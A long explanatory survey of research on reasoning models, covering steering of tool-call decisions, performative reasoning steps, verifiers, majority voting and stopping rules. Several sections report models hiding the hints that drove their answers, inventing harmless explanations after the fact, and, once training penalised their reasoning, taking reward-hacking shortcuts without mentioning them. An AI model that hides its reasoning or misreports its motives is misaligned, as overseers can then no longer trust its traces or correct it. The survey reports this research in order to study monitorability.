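A predictable decision can still depend on reasoning. If a user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume, the probe may simply detect that no tool fits, which careful reasoning would also conclude. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the decision. They subtracted the average activations before requests that led to no call from the average before requests that led to one, then added or subtracted a multiple of the difference while the model ran. The paper's summary reports that this flipped between 7% and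 79% of decisions. With the strongest steering, the results were:

| Model and test | Changed from no call to call | Changed from call to no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general.

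The traces usually supported the changed decision. Asked to play "Baby Shark", Qwen3-4B normally explained that it had no tool for playing music. When steered, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control, and set the volume to 100. Two AI judges compared steered traces with normal ones. They agreed on 58 of the calls that steering caused in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and judged that in 53 of these the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call.

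However, the results fit a strong early leaning better than a decision completed before the reasoning began. The vector came from activations before the trace, but the researchers added it at every token the model wrote, so it may also have influenced the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with thinking on (26% to 62% of decisions) than with thinking off (18% to 29%). If the trace had no effect on the decision, thinking should have made little difference.

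### Steps written after the model has settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked nine open models step by step through seven reasoning tests. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into probabilities for the next word. They counted a model as committed once it gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the trace had already stated that answer. Commitment and the written trace matched on only 61.9% of steps on average.

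Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58% were what may be called performative steps, in which the model kept writing out deliberation after its commitment had stopped changing. Training affected the mix of mismatches. When a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was compared with one of the same size and design without that training, the share of performative steps fell from 58% to 37%. Confident disagreements between the internal measure and the text rose from 7% to 29%.

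The measure's threshold of 0.3 is low for a four-option question, because a model guessing at random already gives the correct option a probability of about 0.25. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it cannot show when a model commits to a wrong one, which matters most for choice failures.

A further experiment tested directly whether performative steps affect the answer. In 1,733 traces, Li and colleagues replaced one such step with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a step two places away lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and replacing a random step of another kind lowered it by 2.1. The answer therefore depends on other parts of the trace, although replacing a single step rarely makes it wrong.

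The content of performative steps affects the answer on some tasks. Replacing these steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a test of symbolic logic, and raised it by 9.7 points on a test of tracking shuffled objects. Li and colleagues conclude that models ignore the content of performative steps, but this is too strong for these tasks, because large effects in opposite directions offset each other in the average.

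### Inserted thoughts

Text placed in a trace can also change the answer dramatically. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, in this case Albert Einstein. The researchers then started the trace with a thought telling the model to leave that item out, and let the model continue. Some of these thoughts gave a plausible reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. The table shows how often the item still appeared:

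| Model | No inserted thought | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

So the trace can affect the answer, not just explain it afterward. But the inserted thoughts were close to orders, and the questions were matters of taste. A model that follows "I must avoid Einstein" might still ignore a subtle step in its own derivation.

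Math problems provide better evidence about derivations. In the interruption experiments, models did much worse on them when they had to answer at or near the start of the trace than when they finished it first. These models needed most of the trace, or at least the computation that went into writing it.

### Difficulty and position

The two sets of findings are compatible because questions differ in how much computation they need. If the network can find the answer while it processes the question, the trace contributes little to the answer. But if the answer takes many calculations that depend on earlier ones, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later.

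Another of Li and colleagues' experiments shows this difference between tests. They cut traces short at a performative step, made the model answer, and compared its accuracy with that after a cut two steps away. A positive number in the table means that the cut at the performative step did less harm:

| Test | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | +10.3 |
| Logical deduction | +8.0 |
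| Tracking shuffled objects | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | −0.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −0.6 |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | −4.5 |

On the first four tests, the model had often settled on a simple answer and the remaining steps were padding. On MATH-500 and GPQA, the supposedly performative steps were no more dispensable than the steps around them. Li and colleagues suggest that the model was still computing its answer at that point, which is plausible, but the comparison can't show it. The figure for PrOntoQA could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the result of the replacement experiment. Li and colleagues attribute the result to rare words and to steps that depend closely on each other.

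Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, cites Ye and colleagues' finding that reasoning influences the answer less and less beyond 70% to 85% of the trace. This fits Wang and Zhu's result for MATH-500, where forced answers became trustworthy at about the same point. On hard questions, then, the model works out much of the answer in the early and middle parts of the trace, and the last part mostly confirms or restates it.

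A trace can be useful and still be a poor record of when the model reached its answer. On ProsQA, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model was right 98.3% of the time, but its internal commitment to an answer matched its text on only 33% of steps. Across 35 combinations of model and test, Li and colleagues found that reasoning tended to help more where this match was worse (a correlation of −0.42). But the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA and is not significant when they compare ranks instead of raw values.

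### Causal importance and sufficiency

An outcome reward reinforces a correct answer whether or not the answer came from the written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to examine how such training affects the link between the reasoning and the answer.

Causal importance measures how much the model's answer changes as it writes its reasoning. The researchers cut the trace after each token k and record p_k, the probability that the model then gives to the answer it finally chose. They compare this with p_T, its probability after the full trace of T tokens, and average the differences:

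CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose the final answer has a probability of 0.1 during the first half of the trace and 0.9 during the second. The divergence is 0.37 at each position in the first half and zero at each position in the second, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero.

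Because CIR is an average over positions, padding lowers it. If the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 comes a tenth of the way through the trace, CIR is only about 0.04, even though the answer still depends just as much on the early reasoning. A low score can mean that the model had its answer before it began to reason, or that it reached it early and kept writing.

Sufficiency measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. A program removes the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. A second model, GPT-4o mini, then answers twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The score, SR, is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. This is a lenient standard, since the trace can omit steps that the second model fills in.

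Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines meet, and causal importance rose. On matrix problems, it became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

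This is probably because the model didn't need written reasoning for many of these puzzles. Where both measures ended below 0.15, training the model to answer without writing any reasoning worked about as well or better.

Fine-tuning the model on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning restored the link between trace and answer. So did adding causal importance and sufficiency to the reward, which raised both measures and matched the accuracy of ordinary training without needing expert traces. Training can therefore make the answer depend on the trace with little loss of accuracy, at least in a small model on puzzles. But accuracy didn't improve, so the weak link was probably not what limited it on these tasks.

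### What the trace mentions and the answer leaves out

Even when something in the trace influences the answer, the user may never hear of it. Young gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. Young searched the trace and the final answer in each case for words related to the hint:

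| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Models varied widely in how often they mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 final answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the trace alone in just 19.6% of cases. Where models mentioned the hint also depended on its type. When they followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both places in 58.8% of cases. When the hint came from leaked or stolen information, they mentioned it only in the trace in 62.7% of cases.

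Length explains some of this imbalance. The keywords include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", and the traces are typically thousands of tokens long. If a keyword appeared by chance once per 1,000 tokens, 95% of 3,000-token traces would contain one, compared with 18% of 200-token answers. Chance alone would then put 78% of cases in the trace-only group and about 1% in the answer-only group. Chance matches are less of a concern for words such as "stolen" and "leaked", which are unlikely to appear by accident. Some models may also have chosen the wrong option without using the hint.

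A trace can also mention a hint without acknowledging its influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same models, used a keyword search and found the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. When AI judges assessed the stricter question of whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Despite having the highest rate, the DeepSeek model left the hint out of the final answer in 92.5% of its cases.

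Asking a model afterwards doesn't reliably reveal the reason for its answer. Hao and colleagues inserted thoughts into models' reasoning traces, then asked the models why they had left out Einstein or another expected item. When the inserted reason was extreme, the models disclosed it in only 1% to 18% of cases and otherwise made up harmless explanations, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. When the reason was plausible, they disclosed it in 14% to 71% of cases.

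Some of these rates may be too low. The researchers seem to have asked a follow-up question even when the item was still on the list, since they report 30,000 questions, one for every inserted thought. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of cases with a plausible reason. Excluding those cases could raise its disclosure rate from 35% to as much as 63%.

### Penalising the reasoning itself

Developers may be tempted to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning traces when those traces reveal unwanted behaviour. Google did this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

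Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

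For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and didn't mention 11. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end, of which the model mentioned 80 and didn't mention 46. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would then have grown to about four times what it was, while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The much larger drop in related terms would mean mainly that the model said less about each shortcut it mentioned.

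This is to be expected if the penalty depends on what the trace mentions. A model that takes a shortcut and mentions it gets the reward minus the penalty, while a model that leaves it out gets the full reward. Training then favours leaving shortcuts out of the trace, which makes the trace a worse guide to how the model reached its answer. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

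Penalising only the final output may still distort the trace. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning. One network writes both texts, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. A penalty unrelated to cheating can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training penalised a model for moving too far from its starting point, the model learned to cheat while its trace described solving the problem properly.

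Anthropic made the same kind of accidental training mistake as Google more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood Research warns that after such training, developers may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an innocent error, and that later models trained on these traces could inherit the habit. It adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading traces.

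Changes to the network's design could also move reasoning out of the text. The September 2026 newsletter *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a network do more computation between written tokens. The report did not describe this as having been a problem in practice so far for OpenAI's Astra model.

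## How can the right answer be picked from several attempts?

The more often a model attempts a question, the more likely it is to produce the right answer at least once. But users don't have an answer key, so the system has to choose which attempt to deliver. If it chooses badly, the user can still get a wrong answer when one of the attempts was right. The method that takes the least compute is to choose the most common final answer. The main alternative is to have a verifier judge the attempts.

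### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks the most common final answer, even if it gets less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. With 50 attempts, the right answer will almost always get the most votes.

However, if one wrong answer comes up in 45% of attempts on average, the right answer usually loses the vote, and adding attempts makes this more likely. The right answer wins about 41% of the time with 16 attempts, 29% with 100 and 4% with 1,000. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that voting picks the right one falls to zero as the number of attempts grows.

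*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on 198 GPQA questions, with 64 attempts at each. Compared with a single attempt, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were mostly small. If the right answer appears in 20% of attempts and loses the vote, accuracy on that question falls by at most 20 points, while a right answer that appears in half of the attempts and wins raises it by up to 50.

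Strong agreement between attempts did not reliably mean that the majority was right. On the questions where attempts agreed most, the majority was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing. Confidence in a single attempt did not help either. When one of Qwen's attempts went against the majority, Qwen typically still rated that attempt's choice hundreds of millions of times more probable than any other option. This is probably because the model writes its choice after its reasoning, so the probability mostly reflects what the reasoning concluded, whether or not it was sound.

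In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open models attempt each of 150 competition mathematics problems 16 times. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one attempt was right 87.7% of the time. In 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, then, a right answer was available but not chosen, although the small sample leaves a range of 32% to 56%. In the other cases, no selection method could have helped because every attempt was wrong.

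When a weaker model makes thousands of attempts, selecting the right answer becomes the larger problem. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that voting over attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct stays near 43% accuracy on 128 mathematics problems, while the share with at least one correct attempt reaches 98%. The attempts come from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which found that on many problems the model reached the correct answer only rarely, so voting missed it. Some of those rare successes are probably lucky guesses.

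Ma and Zhang also tried overruling the vote when enough of eight additional responses agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model almost never overruled the vote. Programs written by the model did better, correcting 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introducing none when at least six of the eight had to agree. A more accurate second model corrected up to 9 errors per 100, but no combination clearly beat using that second model alone, even when it made only eight attempts.

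Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Iyengar calculates that mixing attempts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would gain 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### The ceiling on verifier selection

A verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only once in a hundred attempts, which voting almost never does. But it also accepts some wrong answers. Suppose 10% of candidates are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it passes 90 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Half of the answers it passes are wrong, and generating more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

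Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that delivers one of the accepted candidates at random. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct ones that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. With N independent attempts, the chance of delivering a correct answer is:

S = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the ceiling. In the example, s is 0.18 and the ceiling is 0.09/0.18 = 50%:

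| Attempts | At least one is correct | The delivered answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

The ceiling depends mainly on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. It would rise to 91% if the verifier accepted only 1% of them, but to only 53% if the verifier instead accepted every correct answer. The same verifier is much less useful on harder problems. When only 1% of candidates are correct, 92% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

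Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a verifier sometimes passes wrong answers, extra attempts cannot raise accuracy beyond a certain limit, because they do not make an accepted answer more likely to be right. They tested this on programming tasks, using a benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, so some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

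Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite result and describes it as a replication. 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar's figures are the share of wrong programs that pass, while the other finding is about the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 3% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 22%.

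More attempts can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Easy problems tend to get an accepted solution early, so the problems that need many attempts are mostly hard ones, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero.

The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so responses to it focus on how good a verifier can become. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) argues that a language model judges better when it uses a finer scale, repeats its evaluation and assesses separate criteria. But repetition helps only if the errors differ between judgements. In Iyengar's analysis of MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong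 answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and overall success barely changed. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine judgements raised overall success by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

A system can also deliver the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one. Its maximum accuracy then depends on how often the top-scoring candidates are correct. The best selector for one task can be a poor one for another. Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500 by picking the top-scoring candidate, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it reached only about 43%, less than a single judgement did.

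Checking can also lower the success rate when there is only one attempt to choose from. On a set of real software issues, a coding agent resolved 32.5% with one attempt per issue. When a verifier had to approve the attempt first, the rate fell to 25.1% because the verifier rejected some correct solutions.

### Do models recognise better than they produce?

A model that selects from its own attempts relies on recognising correct answers better than it produces them, a difference called the generation–verification gap. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on difficult mathematics by having three models check their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly.

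This is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly. On a problem where most of its steps were wrong, it could do better by rejecting them all. A fair comparison has to account for such guessing.

Factual questions are easier to study because researchers can control what a model has seen. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, one of which was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact, then asked open-ended questions ("What is the cure?") and yes-or-no questions about right and wrong answers.

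All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and for a while they could judge answers well above chance but almost never gave the right one. Further training usually closed this gap, though the training loss did not show when it opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly. A model may therefore recognise a fact it cannot produce either because it has not yet learned it well enough or because it has partly forgotten it.

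The same pattern appears in large commercial models. Asked for the final score of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, an average of 84%. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so a model that recognised 68% of the scores and guessed the rest would also average 84%. Allowing for guesses therefore shrinks the gap between recalling scores and recognising them from 34 points to 18. More reasoning effort made little difference.

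Some of a model's knowledge may never appear in its output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who published a record or wrote a book. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared several ways of ranking them. It measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one ranked higher. Some rankings used only the model's output probabilities. Another used a probe trained on the model's internal activations to recognise correct answers to other questions.

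The probe's rankings showed about 40% more knowledge than the best ranking from output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, but the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones.

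For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. In these cases the model had the information, but its 1,000 attempts never produced the answer. The form of the answers could explain part of the effect, since the added ones were always real names and some of the model's own may have been garbled.

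The results also show how much better selection could do:

| How the answer was chosen from 1,000 samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No sampling (most probable token at each step) | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Probe | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Answer key | 44.3% |

Choosing with the probe gained 2.5 points over not sampling, while choosing with the answer key gained 23. Gekhman and colleagues point out that many of the correct answers the probe missed may have been guesses, which the model had no way to identify as correct.

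Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report an even larger gap in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*. The correct answer matched Llama-3-8B's most probable token on 17.2% of questions and one of its top five on 57.9%. But they counted a match whenever a token shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so many of these matches could be coincidences.

A model can also learn to produce a new answer before it learns to reject the old one. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to one of their invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models soon produced only the new answer. Yet when asked, they still confirmed both answers. The new training text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real news seldom does either. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position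 a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

DeepSeek found that models trained on final answers could solve hard problems and still approve obviously faulty proofs. We therefore can't assume a generation–verification gap, where models are better at checking answers than producing them. Two systems from 2026 train the ability to judge directly.

### V1: a tournament between solutions

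A common way for a model to choose among its own solutions is to score each one separately. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found that the scores often bunch together at the top. On one programming problem, a model gave 12 of its 16 solutions the maximum of 10 and picked one that was too slow. Their system compares solutions in pairs instead:

1. The model writes a set of solutions, usually 16.
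2. The same model reads two solutions side by side and rates each from 1 to 10. The first pairs are random, and further comparisons ensure that every solution has met a minimum number of opponents.
3. The system ranks the solutions by their weighted share of wins. The weight of a comparison is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum for near-ties.
4. As in a Swiss-system chess tournament, it then pairs solutions with similar records that have not yet met, updates the ranking and repeats this until the budget runs out.
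5. It delivers the top-ranked solution.

For example, if a solution beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9. Its score is (6/9)/(7/9), or 0.86, because the clear win counts for much more than the narrow loss.

With 16 solutions per problem, comparing solutions in pairs raised accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, from 66.1% to 73.3% for gpt-oss-20b and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Gains on the mathematics competition HMMT were 10.0 and 6.7 points, but that test has only 30 problems, so these are gains of three and two problems. In one case, only 1 of the 16 solutions was correct, so majority voting could not have found it. Scoring each solution separately gave the correct one 8 and a wrong one 10, but the tournament of paired comparisons ranked the correct one first.

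The method also worked on 300 real software issues, using eight candidate fixes per issue from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taking the first fix resolved 26.3% of the issues, scoring each fix separately resolved 28.3%, and comparing fixes in pairs resolved 33.3%. The model judging the fixes had only the issue description and the proposed changes, and could not run code.

Pairwise comparison also did better than separate scoring when both used the same number of model calls. With 64 calls for writing and judging together, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming tests with pairwise comparison and 33% with separate scoring. Pairwise comparison still used slightly more compute, since each comparison has to read two solutions. The tournament contributed less than the comparisons. On 131 problems, it scored 76.3%, compared with 72.5% for random pairings, a difference of five problems.

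Singh and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write and judge solutions at the same time. Ordinary training used eight solutions per problem. Theirs used four solutions and four pairwise judgements of them, with test cases supplying the truth. The judge's reward for a pair is the average of two terms, one for each solution:

term = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

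Here v is the model's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A judge that rates a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 receives 0.9, while a judge that rates them 0.7 and 0.3 receives 0.

The cut-off prevents the model from rating everything 0.5 as a safe guess. A second rule requires at least one solution in every training pair to be correct. Otherwise, the model could earn rewards by writing empty programs and then correctly rejecting them.

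On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the trained model reached 53.9% after its tournament, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score solutions separately. Even without selection, it scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than the model with ordinary training, although it had practised on half as many solutions.

### Parallel thinking: generate, verify and refine

Selection alone cannot go beyond the solutions a model has already written. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, use the verifier's criticism to write better ones. Their system for competitive programming runs up to 16 independent threads. Each thread goes through up to 16 rounds:

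1. The model writes a program.
2. The same model judges it eight times, explaining its reasoning each time.
3. If all eight verdicts are positive, the thread stops.
4. Otherwise, the system picks one negative verdict at random, and the model revises the program in response to it.

Once every thread has finished, the system compares the programs from all threads and rounds and returns the one with the most positive verdicts. It breaks ties in favour of earlier rounds, because a mistaken criticism can ruin a correct program.

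The model, built on ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS, first learned to judge about 160,000 programs whose correctness was known from tests. At the start it recognised 96% of the correct programs, but 22% of those it approved were wrong. Training cut that share to 11%. It also raised the model's accuracy at writing programs on the first attempt from about 20% to 26%, even though this stage included no training on writing them. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved about as many as before. Learning to judge seems to have helped it choose better among approaches it already had, without widening its search. Later training on writing programs did widen the search, raising the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from under 60% to 73%.

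On 456 hard competition problems, a single attempt by the final model succeeded about 34% of the time. The full system solved 61%, using an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting solved 46%. The full system's score matches the share of problems that an earlier version of the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Training the model on the whole procedure added little, since a model trained on the separate tasks reached 60%.

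The verifier still limited accuracy. In a test with eight programs per problem and no revision, choosing a program by one verdict gave 43% accuracy, choosing by eight verdicts gave 48%, and choosing with an answer key would have given 54%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to tell right programs from wrong ones limits accuracy more than the number of verdicts does.

### Several attempts or one longer trace?

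At equal token counts, revising one program worked better than writing several and choosing among them. With about 160,000 tokens, revision reached 49% accuracy and independent attempts reached 45%. Revision levelled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Adding more threads then raised accuracy to 61%, but this took about 15 times as many tokens.

These counts may leave out many of the tokens used for checking. A program took about 60,000 tokens to write, and after the verification training a verdict took about 10,000. One program with eight verdicts would use 140,000 tokens, which leaves too few for a second program within 160,000. Either the verdicts had become much shorter or the totals exclude them. Excluding them would make both revision and independent attempts appear to use fewer tokens than they do relative to a single long trace. It would affect the comparison between revision and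 independent attempts less, since both use verdicts. When checking takes a lot of compute, *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) recommends verifiers that return a score without writing out their reasoning.

Revision does not always beat independent attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which independent attempts did better because models could not correct their earlier solutions. Zhang and colleagues' model, by contrast, had been trained to find errors in programs, so it could base each revision on the errors it found.

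None of this work directly compares several attempts with one uninterrupted trace. The closest is Bulut's small study, where one model did better by continuing a long trace than by using the same number of tokens on fresh attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, accuracy also rose steadily with the logarithm of trace length, but they could not extend the traces much further because one training step with traces of about 100,000 tokens took four hours on 256 processors.

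The same total number of tokens can also require different amounts of computation. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the trace's length. One trace of 960,000 tokens needs about 16 times as much attention computation as 16 traces of 60,000, and the shorter traces can run at the same time.

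## When should a model stop thinking and start to answer?

After each step of a trace, a model can either answer or keep reasoning. Another step takes time and computation, and it may turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. The model should answer once the expected gain in correctness from another step no longer justifies the time and computation.

### The stopping problem

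Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, describe this decision with two probabilities. π is the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now, and Φ is the chance that it is right if the model reasons on to its usual end. If the rest of the reasoning takes K tokens on average, at a price of λ per token, the value of continuing is:

Φ − π − λK

Suppose the current answer has a 60% chance of being right. Further reasoning would correct half of the wrong answers, which adds 20 points, and make 5% of the right ones wrong, which subtracts 3. Continuing would therefore raise the chance of a right answer by 17 points, to 77%. If a user would accept 1,000 more tokens of reasoning for each point gained, the model should continue only if it needs at most 17,000 more tokens.

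The model cannot observe either probability, because it has no answer key and can be very confident in a wrong answer. Φ also depends on text that the model has not written yet. On problems with known answers, researchers can estimate both probabilities by forcing an answer partway through a trace and letting the model continue several times from the same point. In ordinary use, a stopping rule has to rely on indirect signals.

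Deciding when to stop requires estimating both the chance that the current answer is right and the chance, Φ, that the trace will end correctly if reasoning continues. Two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly while their current answers have 75% and 25% chances of being right. The model should stop reasoning in the first case and continue in the second. Tracking Φ over time doesn't remove the need for both estimates, because an accurate forecast already accounts for any damage that further reasoning is likely to do, so on average it stays level even while the current answer gets worse.

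In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the two probabilities diverge. At 90 points where a small model had a right answer, they inserted into the trace a false statement that a wrong answer was correct. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 94% of the time when it kept reasoning, about as often as without the false statement.

They also measured how often further reasoning loses a right answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 held a correct answer at 379 places in its traces on MATH-500, and they continued the reasoning four times from each place. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, much less than you would expect from the counts of harmful overthinking on image and multiple-choice questions. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the places, so a few problems caused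 most of the losses.

### Fixed budgets and "Wait"

The simplest stopping rule sets a number of tokens in advance. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to enforce this rule called budget forcing. If the reasoning reaches the limit, a program inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model has to answer. If the model tries to finish too early, the program blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait" instead. In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" is added, it rereads the question and corrects its answer to three.

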